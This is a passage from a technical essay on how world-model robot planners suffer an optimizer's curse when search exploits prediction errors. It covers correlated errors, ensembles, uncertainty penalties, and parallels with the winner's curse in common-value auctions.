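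Most benchmarks let the robot replan as it goes and record only whether it succeeds in the end. Tian and colleagues instead ran one CEM search per problem, with 30 rounds of 300 samples. After every round, they executed the search's current plan in the simulator from the starting position. Their main example is Wall, a task in which a dot must pass through a door into another room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that a pretrained image network would compute for future camera images.

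On 148 Wall problems, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the real cost fell until round 11 and then rose. With a second world model, LeWM, success fell less on two other tasks. It went from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidate plans from single rounds of the search on Wall. About 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs in round 10, compared with 44% in round 20. On a fixed list with normally distributed errors, this share doesn't depend on the number of options, but a search that follows its own estimates can move to plans for which the share is lower.

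The researchers then tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. For each, they took the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved and counted how many the final plan failed. In seven combinations, it failed between 14% and 68% of them. CEM on Wall failed 64 of 122 (52%), and MPPI failed 68%. The other six combinations failed at most 8%, and DINO-WM failed none on PushT (the block-pushing task) or in a maze.

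These rates exaggerate how much searching longer hurts. A problem counts as solved if any of the 30 plans solves it, so a search whose plans alternate between success and failure will end on a failing plan for some problems, even if its plans don't get worse on average. On Wall, the plan after round 11 solved about 83 of the 122 problems and therefore failed about 39. On Cube, the final plan failed 25 of 152, but even the plan from the best single round failed about 16. The falling success rate on Wall is stronger evidence that searching longer hurts than the 52% is, because it compares the same problems at two fixed points in the search.

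The most dramatic result, on Wall, comes from a flaw in the training data. The dot moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, though its error on the training task had looked normal. The underestimate grows with the size of the action, much as in the linear example, and the search found plans with actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plans succeeded 82% of the time and CEM lost only 5% of the problems it had solved. They don't report such a flaw for Cube, where CEM lost 16%, or for Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, where it lost 47%.

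Limiting actions to the range in the training data removes only some of the adversarial plans. On Wall, it raised success from 39% to 52%, but it lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions lay outside that range. The others were ordinary on their own, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues found that several scores based on a model's own predictions were poor at identifying its bad plans. They tested whether the scores could separate plans that still worked from plans that had turned adversarial, on problems that an earlier round had solved. On a measure where perfect separation gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, the predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Scores for how unusual the predicted states looked got at most 0.63. The planner had selected these plans because their predicted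 end lay near the goal, and in nearly all of them that end was as close to the training data as a real image would be, though the actions may be unfamiliar.

Their own remedy, the round-trip check, compares the planned actions with the predicted states. A small second network learns from the recordings to infer which actions lead from one state to the next. Because these world models predict only one state for every block of five actions, many different blocks connect the same two states, so the network infers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a network that had to infer each action did no better than guessing the average.

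During planning, the check adds a penalty to the predicted cost $\hat c(a)$ of every candidate:

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \bigl\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the number of blocks, $s(a_t)$ is the planned sum of the actions in block $t$, and $g$ is the sum that the second network infers from the predicted states. The weight $\lambda$ is rescaled every round to suit the spread of the costs. The penalty can work without reliably identifying adversarial plans, as long as it is larger for the best-rated adversarial plan than for the best working plan by more than the difference in their predicted costs.

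With the check, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, while planning took at most 3.1% longer. On Wall, stopping CEM at its best round gave only 56%, penalizing disagreement among five versions of the model gave 61%, and checking single actions instead of sums gave 64%.

But the search also optimizes against the check, so it can find plans that both networks wrongly accept. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, success with the check fell to 65% on Wall but stayed about the same on Cube and TwoRoom. The check can also lower success where the planner already works well. It did not significantly help any of the six planners that had lost few problems, and for one of them, on PushT, success dropped from 67% to 52%.

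Replanning reduces the damage on Wall as well. In the benchmark's own procedure, each search stops after ten rounds, and a new search can start from where the dot ends up. CEM then solved 88% of the problems with its second plan, compared with 89% with the check. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

### Telling a bad search from a bad prediction

More search may help if the search missed a good plan, but it may worsen the results if the model overrated the plan that failed. Jia and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing the predicted cost of a known solution with the lowest predicted cost among the candidates. They call it a search failure if the known solution has the lower predicted cost, and a scoring failure otherwise.

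They then ran CEM with four times as many samples per round and compared the results. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation, across tasks, between the change in predicted cost and the change in real cost.

| Task and world model | Search failures | Successes, normal search | Successes, fourfold search | Correlation of cost changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 29 of 34 | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.51 |
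| PushT, JEPA-WM | 23 of 28 | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 0 of 67 | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 0 of 85 | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 | −0.02 |

On PushT, where most failures were search failures, a lower predicted cost tended to come with a lower real cost. On Metaworld, the robot-arm tasks, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with either model, but the changes in predicted cost had almost no relation to the changes in real cost. This contrast, which the researchers had predicted before measuring the real costs of the larger search, is clear for DINO-WM but uncertain for JEPA-WM. The numbers of successes fit the contrast less well, because JEPA-WM gained more from the larger search on Metaworld than on PushT, though the gain on Metaworld could be chance.

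A smaller search didn't help on Metaworld either. With 30 samples per round instead of 300, DINO-WM solved nine of 28 tasks, down from 13, and all its failures were still scoring failures. Even 450 predictions were enough to find a plan that the model rated at least as highly as the known solution.

On Metaworld, the planner's measure of distance to the goal worked well on real states but poorly on predicted ones. Applied to the states the robot actually reached, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5. Applied to the predicted states, it scored 0.54. To confirm that the quality of the predictions matters, Jia and colleagues stored the model's numbers with less precision while keeping the PushT tasks and the planner the same. At full precision, 22% of DINO-WM's failures on 32 tasks were scoring failures. The share rose to 80% at six bits and 100%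 at three bits.

Two other repairs use short excerpts from demonstrations whose start and end match the robot's current position and goal. The first, a warm start, includes 100 excerpts among CEM's initial samples and then searches as usual. The second executes the average of the 30 closest excerpts without using the world model. On PushT, the warm start solved about 80 of 96 tasks and averaging solved 44. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging solved 127 and the warm start about 100. Using the world model to choose the best-rated of the same 30 excerpts solved at most 87, which was worse than averaging the excerpts.

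Averaging depends on knowing where the robot's hand should end up. When the matching left out that information, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. Much of its lead over the warm start also came from placing the hand correctly, and the difference in how often the two methods placed the object correctly could be due to chance.

### Two explanations for the failures on Wall

Jia and colleagues also tested DINO-WM on Wall, where CEM failed 25 of 64 tasks. In 19 of those failures, a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than any plan in CEM's final round. They therefore attribute most failures on Wall to search, although Tian and colleagues found the clearest adversarial plans with CEM on Wall.

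The two results are compatible because the studies compare the final plan with different plans. Suppose the search passes through a working plan with a predicted cost of 0.5 and ends with a failing plan at 0.3, but never tries the scripted path, which would have 0.1. The final plan is a search failure because the scripted path has a lower predicted cost. It is also adversarial because the model predicts success, and the search replaces a working plan with it because its predicted cost is lower. On all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the failing plan with a working plan from the search, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

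A search failure therefore doesn't show that the model ranks the other candidates correctly, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. On Wall, they also recorded only the final round, so some of the 19 could be scoring failures if an earlier round included a candidate with a lower cost than the scripted path. The planners also differ slightly. One keeps ten elites and plans 30 steps ahead, and the other keeps 30 elites and plans 25 steps ahead.

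More search may not solve the problem either. Jia and colleagues didn't try a larger search on Wall, but Tian and colleagues did. With three times as many samples per round, success rose from 39% to 45%, which could be chance, and with twice as many rounds it fell to 28%. Adding excerpts from demonstrations to CEM's first samples helped much more, raising the number of tasks solved from 39 to 59 out of 64. The excerpts include paths through the door, so CEM no longer had to find one through random movements. Averaging the excerpts solved only three tasks, because the demonstrations pass through the door at different times.

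## Does one shared model make the bias smaller or larger?

A planner gets all its estimates from one model, so when the model overrates one plan, it often overrates others too. For errors of a given size, this lowers the average disappointment, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which plan ranks first. But the same error can spoil the fallback plan, the next search and the decision whether to act. Further predictions from the same model only repeat the error.

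### An error common to all options

In an example from Smith and Winkler, reprinted in Ben-Haim's notes, a client chooses between two equally valuable options. The estimate of each option's value is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, and the client then picks an overrated option. If the errors are always the same, as they could be for two plans to develop one oil field, the client picks an overrated option only half the time, and the errors average out to zero.

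The effect is similar for longer lists and partly correlated errors. Suppose that every error has standard deviation $s$ and that any two errors have correlation $r$. Each error is then the sum of a shared part and a candidate-specific part:

$$e_i = s\left(\sqrt{r}\,c + \sqrt{1-r}\,u_i\right),$$

where $c$ and all the $u_i$ are independent standard normal draws. If the options are equally valuable, the one with the largest $u_i$ has the highest estimate. The shared part $c$ plays no role in the choice and averages zero, which leaves

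$$\text{disappointment} = m_N\, s\,\sqrt{1-r} .$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the disappointment falls from $0.85s$ to $0.38s$ for three options and from $3.8s$ to $1.7s$ for 9,000.

This comparison keeps the total size of the errors fixed. If the three estimates keep their independent errors and a wrong oil price also raises or lowers all of them together, the average disappointment stays the same. Sharing a model therefore reduces the bias only if the shared error replaces candidate-specific error.

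Smith and Winkler add that negative correlation should increase the disappointment. With two options whose errors are always equal and opposite, the disappointment is $0.80s$, compared with $0.56s$ for independent errors. A single flaw in a world model can cause negatively correlated errors. If the model predicts that a block will end up further left than it really does, it overrates plans that leave the block to the right of the goal and underrates plans that leave it to the left. But if $N$ errors all have the same correlation with one another, that correlation can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, so on a long list this kind of negative correlation makes almost no difference.

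The shared part doesn't affect the ranking, but all of it stays in the predicted value. That matters when one of the options is to do nothing, because the value of doing nothing doesn't depend on the model. For example, three projects might each be worth 10 million euros, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2 million. The client goes ahead with the project that has the highest estimate if that estimate exceeds the cost.

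| Cost of a project | Right decision | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | Decline | 67% | 31% |
| 9 million | Go ahead | 3% | 31% |

With independent errors, one of the three estimates is nearly always high enough, so the client goes ahead too readily but seldom misses a good project. With a shared error, the client goes ahead with bad projects and misses good ones equally often, and is again disappointed after going ahead. When the projects cost 11 million and the client goes ahead, the estimate is 2.3 million too high on average, because the client only goes ahead when the shared error is large and positive.

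This problem affects a robot that could stop and ask for help, but not one that has to move in any case. Some planners can't compare their best plan with stopping. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a robot planner whose ranking step only compares candidates with one another and gives no figure for how good the best one is.

### Two opposite claims about correlation

The slides *Optimizer's Curse in Project Portfolio Selection*, by Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck of the Helsinki University of Technology, cite Smith and Winkler for the claim that "positively correlated errors aggravate the curse." Smith and Winkler say the opposite in the passage that Ben-Haim reprints. Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck may have confused correlated errors with correlated true values. According to a Chinese-language summary of Smith and Winkler's paper, positive correlation among the true values increases the curse,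 while positive correlation among the estimates reduces it.

Both statements in the summary hold in the normal model. Let the true values have standard deviation $\tau$ and correlation $\rho$ with each other, and let the errors be independent of them. Only the differences between options affect the choice, so $\tau^2(1-\rho)$ and $s^2(1-r)$ replace $\tau^2$ and $s^2$ in the earlier formulas:

$$\text{disappointment} = m_N\,\frac{s^2(1-r)}{\sqrt{\tau^2(1-\rho)+s^2(1-r)}} .$$

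The table gives the results for three options when the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of one.

| Correlation of true values | Correlation of errors | Disappointment | True gain over an average option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

If the true values are highly correlated, the options are nearly equal in value and the errors largely determine the choice, whereas the true values largely determine it if the errors are highly correlated. Late in a planner's search, the candidates resemble each other, so both correlations are probably high, as in the last row. The best-looking candidate then differs little from the others in true value or in error, and the fraction of its apparent advantage that is real is the same as with no correlation.

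Although correlated errors reduce the agency's bias, they make matters worse in one way, by making a very bad funding round more likely. Salo and colleagues consider an agency that funds 20 of 100 research proposals. Suppose all the proposals are equally good. With independent errors, the funded projects are overrated by $1.4s$ on average. This figure has a standard deviation of only $0.15s$ from one round to the next, because the errors of 20 projects partly average out. With a correlation of 0.8, the average overestimate falls to $0.6s$, but its standard deviation rises to $0.9s$. An average overestimate of more than $2s$ occurs in about 6% of rounds with this correlation, and practically never with independent errors.

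### Errors that only similar plans share

A world model's errors are unlikely to be equally correlated across all plans. If the model has the wrong friction for one side of a block, for example, the error affects only plans that push on that side. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally valuable plans, 50 that push a block from the left and 50 that push it from the right. The error in each plan's estimated value has standard deviation $s$, and four fifths of the variance comes from an error shared by all plans in the same group.

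| Errors of the 100 plans | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| All independent | $2.5s$ |
| Shared within each group, opposite between groups | $1.7s$ |
| Shared within each group, independent between groups | $1.5s$ |
| Correlation of 0.8 between all plans | $1.1s$ |

In the third case, choosing among the 50 plans in a group adds about $1.0s$ to the overestimate, and choosing between the two groups adds another $0.5s$. The total is still well below the overestimate from 100 independent errors.

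But the planner's second choice is hardly better. It comes from the same group as the first about nine times in ten, and it is overrated by about $1.4s$ on average. The best plan from the other group is overrated by only $0.5s$, so if the first choice fails, the planner would do better to try that plan than its second choice.

A second search has the same weakness. If it draws 100 new plans from the same two groups, it picks the same group about nine times in ten, because the group's error hasn't changed. A firm that doubts its best-looking project can order a new study from a consultant who hasn't seen the first one. If the consultant's errors are independent of the first study's, they average zero for that project, even though the first study's error helped to select that project. Replanning did help on Wall, but there the planner had a new observation as well as new predictions.

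### An error in the predicted state can change the ranking

The shared error in these examples is in the predicted value, but a world model's errors are in the predicted state. Because the cost is a squared distance to the goal, shifting every predicted state by the same amount can change the costs by different amounts.

Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and plan A would actually end at −3 and plan B at 1. Their squared distances from the goal are 9 and 1, so B is better. If the model predicts every end position 2 units too far to the right, it places A at −1 and B at 3. The predicted squared distances are then 1 and 9, so the planner chooses A. The shift has the same effect as moving the goal 2 units to the left. If the end positions differed only in height, a sideways shift would not change the ranking.

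In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using four families of world models and four simulated tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidate plans per state. They executed every plan in the simulator, then split each model's error into a shared part, which is the average error over the 300 plans, and each plan's deviation from that average. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

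They then corrected one part at a time, using the real outcomes. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the smaller, candidate-specific part improved the ranking more and led to better results from the 30 best-rated plans. Correcting the shared part had no clear advantage on either measure in any of the 16. But correcting the shared part worked better in a separate test with LeWM on PushT and Reacher, where the researchers executed the average of the selected plans. They could not determine which difference between the two tests caused the reversal.

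The size of the shared part also depends on which plans are compared. The 300 candidates came from the last round of a CEM search, so they resembled each other. When Min and colleagues compared only four plans with different actions from each starting state, the candidate-specific part made up between 49% and 76% of the error, and more than half in 15 of 16 combinations. A test on the final candidates may therefore understate the damage a model's errors do early in a search, when the planner is still choosing between different kinds of plans.

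### When better predictions don't improve the choice

Researchers had seen that accurate predictions don't always lead to good choices before these world models existed. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called this problem "objective mismatch" because training makes a model's predictions as accurate as possible, while the planner needs the model to lead it to high rewards. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned with it. The correlation was 0.59 when they measured accuracy on expert demonstrations, 0.34 on data from the planner's own trials and −0.06 on data from the whole range of possible states.

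Lambert and colleagues also altered the last layer of one network, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner fail. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its validation data slightly improved. Such a change is unlikely to arise by accident, but it shows that a good accuracy score doesn't rule out bad plans. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) uses a similar idea as a test, keeping a model's total prediction error fixed while moving the error between parts of the state that matter for the decision and parts that don't.

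Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, build on the work of Min and colleagues and ask which improvements in prediction lead to better choices. For each starting state, they took 128 candidate plans from the final round of a CEM search and executed them all in the simulator. Every version of a model then chose from these same plans, whose outcomes were known. At the outset, 35% to 83% of the variance of the errors in predicted cost, depending on the model and task, came from error that was the same for every candidate from a given starting state and so could not affect the planner's choice.

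The team then continued the training of six published models, two of DINO-WM and four of LeWM, in three ways:

- Recipe P simply trained the model further on the recorded data.
- Recipe O also trained it on the recorded data, but combined real outcomes with the original model's predictions as targets.
- Recipe B worked like recipe O but added candidates from the planner's own searches, together with their real outcomes.

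On the states the team used for development, prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model and recipe, by up to 23%, but the choice of plans improved significantly in only seven. Adding the planner's own candidates to the training data made no detectable difference for any of the six models, although one might expect training on the plans the search favours to correct the errors that mislead it.

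Recipe P cut DINO-WM's error on PushT by 23% and closed half of the gap between the original model's choices and those based on real outcomes. Recipe B cut LeWM's error on Cube by the same percentage, but the model's choices got no better. Training changed 80% of them. Of all choices, 13% improved, 16% got worse, and the rest were no better or worse.

To explain this, Lu and colleagues isolate the part of the error that can change the choice. Let $\hat c_k$ be the predicted cost of plan $k$ and $c_k$ the cost calculated from its real outcome. Multiplying all the predicted costs by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ leaves the ranking as it is. What remains after the best such adjustment is $u_k = a\hat c_k + b - c_k$. If the planner chooses plan $j$ and the best plan is $k^*$, then

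$$c_j - c_{k^*} = a(\hat c_j - \hat c_{k^*}) + u_{k^*} - u_j \;\le\; 2\max_k |u_k| ,$$

because the chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost and the first term on the right therefore can't be positive. If the remaining error never exceeds 0.1, the chosen plan costs at most 0.2 more than the best one. If the best plan is ahead of all the others by more than 0.2, the planner is certain to choose it. *World Action Planner* derives a similar limit, but from the model's full prediction error, so a shared error loosens the limit even if it has no effect on the choice.

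The remaining error fell by 19% in the PushT example and 3% in the Cube example. Across all 18 combinations, the reduction in this error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices on new test states, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared prediction error. The difference between these two correlations is uncertain because the 18 combinations came from only six original models. A simpler, preregistered measure, the change in how often a model orders two candidates correctly, had a correlation of 0.73.

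The planner's cost may be a second problem on Cube. Min and colleagues found that it was nearly useless there even when they calculated it from real outcomes. Among states where no two plans tied, its average rank correlation with the real distance to the goal was between −0.06 and 0.06 for four models. Better predictions could hardly help with such a cost. Lu and colleagues, however, blame the cost for at most 20% of choices on any task and the predictions for more than that on every task. They only check whether the first choice is close to the best, while Min and colleagues correlate the whole list. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Min and colleagues found no clear gain among the 30 best-rated plans either.

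Training can also lower the prediction error by making the model more timid. If a model can't tell in which direction a plan will move the block, it reduces its squared error by predicting that all plans end up in nearly the same place. Min and colleagues write $g$ for the size of the predicted differences between plans relative to the real ones, and $\cos\theta$ for how well their directions agree. The relative squared error is then

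$$1 + g^2 - 2g\cos\theta .$$

For a given positive $\cos\theta$, this error is lowest at $g=\cos\theta$. When the cosine is 0.3, a model gets its lowest error by predicting differences 0.3 times as large as the real ones. When the researchers trained LeWM further on PushT, $g$ fell from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 model steps ahead, while the directions did not detectably improve. In full planning runs on PushT, the further-trained models had a success rate 6.6 percentage points lower than the original.

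### Averaging the errors of several models

If a single model repeats its mistakes, a planner might do better with several. Lu and colleagues let three checkpoints, versions of a model from separate training runs, score every candidate. Because the checkpoints can differ in the level and spread of their costs, the planner first puts them on a common scale:

$$s_m(k) = \frac{\hat c_m(k) - \text{mean of } \hat c_m}{\text{standard deviation of } \hat c_m},$$

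where $\hat c_m(k)$ is the cost that checkpoint $m$ predicts for plan $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are over all candidates. The subtraction removes any error that a checkpoint adds equally to all its costs. The planner then ranks the plans by their average score, plus a penalty for disagreement between the checkpoints.

On PushT with LeWM and recipe P, the original model succeeded in 88.0% of 250 test scenes, a single further-trained checkpoint in 89.6%, and the three checkpoints together in 92.0%. The three together therefore improved on a single checkpoint by 2.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.5). A single checkpoint with three times as many samples, which uses the same amount of compute during planning, reached only 89.3%. Averaging without the penalty reached 90.8%, so about half of the improvement came from averaging. The improvement on PushT was larger than usual, since the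 average over nine preregistered comparisons was 0.5 points.

Averaging has a limited effect because the checkpoints make many of the same mistakes. Let $f$ be the share of the candidate-specific error variance that is independent between checkpoints. If the plans are equally valuable and the errors are normal, averaging $M$ checkpoints multiplies the disappointment by

$$\sqrt{1 - f + \frac{f}{M}} .$$

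Three fully independent models would reduce the disappointment by 42%. Lu and colleagues estimated the independent share among the best candidates at 0.20 for LeWM on PushT and at 0.09 for DINO-WM on Wall. At those values, three checkpoints would reduce the disappointment by 7% for LeWM and 3% for DINO-WM, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 11% and 5%.

For the same reason, a second checkpoint is a poor check on the first one's choice. With an independent share of 0.20, the second checkpoint repeats on average 80% of the first one's overestimate of the chosen plan. Consultants who all work from the same geological survey would have a similar problem.

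Combining more varied checkpoints should help more. When the team combined one checkpoint from each recipe instead of three from the same recipe, the independent share rose for all six models, to between 0.13 and 0.32. The choices also improved for all six, though not significantly for any one model. But even these checkpoints start from the same published model and learn largely from the same recordings. Any model trained on the flawed Wall recordings, for example, is liable to learn the same wrong step size.

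## What is left of bid shading when there are no rival bidders?

Bidders shade their bids partly to correct for the fact that the winner usually has the highest estimate, and partly to leave a profit margin. A planner doesn't buy the plan it selects, so it needs no profit margin. It can still correct its estimates, but subtracting the same amount from every plan's estimated value leaves their order unchanged. To change its choice, a planner has to subtract more from some plans than others, for instance in proportion to the model's uncertainty about each plan.

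### How much to take off a bid

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, ran laboratory auctions simple enough for an exact calculation. Kagel (2003) describes them in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. The experimenter draws a true value that is the same for every bidder. Each bidder sees a private signal that is equally likely to lie anywhere within a distance $e$ of the true value. All bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays their bid.

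Each signal is right on average, but the highest signal is too high. The $n$ signals divide the interval around the true value, which is $2e$ long, into $n+1$ gaps of equal average length. The highest signal therefore lies one gap below the top of the interval on average, and exceeds the true value by

$$e - \frac{2e}{n+1} = e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1} .$$

If the bidder with the highest signal always wins, a bidder who takes off exactly this much breaks even on average.

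To make a profit, bidders have to take off more. How much more depends on what their rivals do, so economists look for an equilibrium, a way of bidding that no bidder can improve on while the others keep to it. In these auctions, the equilibrium is for everyone to take off $e$. Suppose that $e$ is 12 dollars and that four bidders all take off 12. If one of them bids a dollar more, that bidder pays an extra dollar in the one auction in four they would have won anyway, which averages 25 cents per auction. They also win about one more auction in 24, where a rival's signal was higher by less than a dollar. The two highest signals in those auctions are nearly tied and average 6 dollars above the true value, so taking off 12 leaves the bid about 6 dollars below that value. A profit of 6 dollars in one auction out of 24 also averages 25 cents per auction, so the higher bid gains nothing.

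If everyone took off only 10 dollars, the additional auctions would bring in 4 dollars each, or 17 cents per auction, and each bidder would do better to bid less. For any number of bidders and a common deduction $d$, the gain and the cost of a slightly higher bid balance when

$$\frac{1}{2e}\left(d - e\,\frac{n-2}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e .$$

The table splits this deduction into its two parts, in dollars.

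| Distance e | Bidders | Correction for having the highest signal | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 7.20 | 4.80 |
| 12 | 7 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| 15 | 6 | 10.71 | 4.29 |

With more bidders, the correction grows and competition reduces the margin by the same amount, so the bid doesn't change.

The last row is an example from Casari, Ham and Kagel (2005), *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects, and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*. They credit Wilson (1977), *A bidding model of perfect competition*, with the first equilibrium solution for sealed-bid auctions of this kind. Their formula has another term for signals near the bottom of the range of possible values, where bidders shade their bids less. In their auctions, where true values start at $50, this term is worth $4.29 at a signal of $65 and about 20 cents at $80.

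Kagel's figures for auctions with signals within $12 of the true value agree with the calculation. Given the signals bidders actually received, equilibrium bids would have earned the winner an average of $5.01 with four bidders and $2.76 with seven. The formulas give $4.80 and $3.00, and the differences are well within sampling error.

In this design, the equilibrium bid is also the lowest value the object could have, because no signal is more than $e$ too high. A bidder who wins with it can't lose money, whatever the number of rivals.

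### Bidders who take off too little

The bidders in these auctions often deducted less than the equilibrium amount. Inexperienced bidders lost an average of $1.32 per auction with four bidders and $3.75 with seven. If the bidder with the highest signal had always won, these losses would imply deductions of about $5.70 and $5.50, but bidders would have needed to deduct about $7.00 and $9.20 to break even. They bid below their signals, but apparently by no more when they had more rivals.

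Experience helped most in small groups. Among Kagel and Levin's moderately experienced bidders, winners in groups of three or four made $4.32 on average, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. Winners in groups of six or seven lost $0.54 on average, compared with an equilibrium profit of $4.82.

Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in a comment that shares the original paper's title, *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, object that Kagel and Levin reported no significance tests. In their own tests, they found no significant winner's curse in most cases and only limited evidence of one in the larger groups. The average loss of $0.54 could indeed be due to chance. But winners in the larger groups also earned over $5 less than the equilibrium profit, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The data therefore show that bidders in large groups shaded their bids too little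 to earn the equilibrium profit, but not whether they shaded too little to break even.

Outside the laboratory, bidders may not know how many rivals they have. Kagel reports that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that firms lost money on average on the Gulf leases that drew seven or more bidders. Their preferred explanation was that firms had expected fewer rivals. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a firm that correctly allowed for the usual number would still have overbid on the popular tracts.

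A planner has an exact count of the candidates it has compared. Suppose four plans are equally valuable and each estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere within 12 of the true value. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate is too high by 7.2 on average, just as in the auction. Positive correlation between the errors makes the right correction smaller, so calculating it also requires knowing how strongly they are correlated.

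### What rivals' estimates reveal

Rivals make the winner's curse worse, but they can also help a bidder correct for it, because their bids carry information. Kagel describes experiments with English auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Everyone could see the price at which each rival dropped out, and nobody could return. In equilibrium, the bidder with the lowest signal drops out when the price reaches that signal, so the others learn what it was. Each of them should then assume that their own signal is the highest and value the object at the midpoint between the two. For example, if the lowest signal is 90 and a bidder's own is 108, that bidder should stay in until the price reaches 99.

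The error of a single signal within 12 dollars of the true value has a standard deviation of 6.9 dollars. The error of the midpoint between the lowest and highest signals has a standard deviation of 3.1 dollars with four bidders and 2.0 dollars with seven. The experimental subjects seem to have used some of this information. Inexperienced bidders still lost money in English auctions, but their average loss fell from $1.32 to $0.78 with four bidders and from $3.75 to $1.80 with seven. More experienced bidders behaved as if they were averaging their own signal with those of everyone who had dropped out, which led to almost the same prices as using the midpoint would have.

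A planner learns much less from the plans it rejects than a bidder can learn from rivals' signals. Seven bidders have seven independent signals about one object, but a planner's predictions are about different plans and come from a single model. Even if all the plans were equally valuable, so that every prediction estimated the same number, averaging predictions whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 could never reduce the typical error by more than 11%, even with 9,000 predictions. The midpoint reduces the error by 71% with only seven bidders. If the world model has learned the wrong friction, its predictions for the rejected plans all use that same friction, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

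Having no rivals also means that nobody responds to the planner's choices, unless someone can tamper with the model's inputs and so act as a strategic opponent.

### The same deduction for every plan

If every bidder takes off the same amount, the same company wins the lease but pays less for it. A planner pays no price, so taking a fixed amount $c$ off every estimate has no effect on which plan it carries out:

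$$\arg\max_a\,\bigl(V(a) - c\bigr) = \arg\max_a V(a) .$$

The deduction matters only if the planner can also do nothing, or do something whose value it doesn't have to estimate with the model. If the best-looking plan has an estimated value of 10 and stopping to ask for help is worth 6, stopping is the better choice when the deduction is more than 4.

The right deduction depends on how much of the error the options share. In an earlier example, a client considered three projects that were each worth 10 million euros, with estimates that had a standard deviation of 2 million. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate is 1.7 million too high on average. The next table shows how often the client decides wrongly before and after subtracting 1.7 million.

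| Cost of a project | Right decision | Independent errors, before and after | One shared error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | Decline | 67%, 24% | 31%, 9% |
| 9 million | Go ahead | 3%, 26% | 31%, 64% |

When the errors are independent, the deduction makes the two kinds of mistake about equally common. If the projects instead share one error, choosing among them causes no bias to correct, so the deduction makes the client so cautious that they turn down 64% of the good projects. Similarly, a planner would ask for help far too often if it corrected for 9,000 independent errors when most of its error was shared.

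### A deduction that grows with uncertainty

Unlike a fixed deduction, an uncertainty penalty can change which plan ranks first. In an earlier example, a familiar plan with a true value of 1 competed with unfamiliar plans worth nothing. The standard deviation of the error was 0.2 for the familiar plan and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. A planner that knew these standard deviations could reduce each estimate by a multiple of its own standard deviation.

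| Penalty, in standard deviations | Chooses the familiar plan, 30 unfamiliar | Chooses the familiar plan, 1,000 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 85% | 4% |
| 3 | 99% | 68% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% |

A penalty of two standard deviations is nearly enough for 30 unfamiliar plans but almost useless for 1,000. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so a longer list needs a slightly larger penalty.

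A heavy penalty also keeps the planner close to the recorded behaviour even when a better plan is available. If there is only one unfamiliar plan, with a true value of 3, a planner without a penalty chooses it 97% of the time. With a penalty of four standard deviations, the planner instead chooses the familiar plan, which is worth 1, 88% of the time.

Ben-Haim makes a similar deduction from an option's estimated value $V$ without using probabilities. He gives each option an error scale $s$ and supposes that its true value could be as low as $V - hs$, where $h$ expresses how wrong the estimates might be. An option's robustness is the largest $h$ at which this lowest value still meets a required value $q$, which is $(V-q)/s$.

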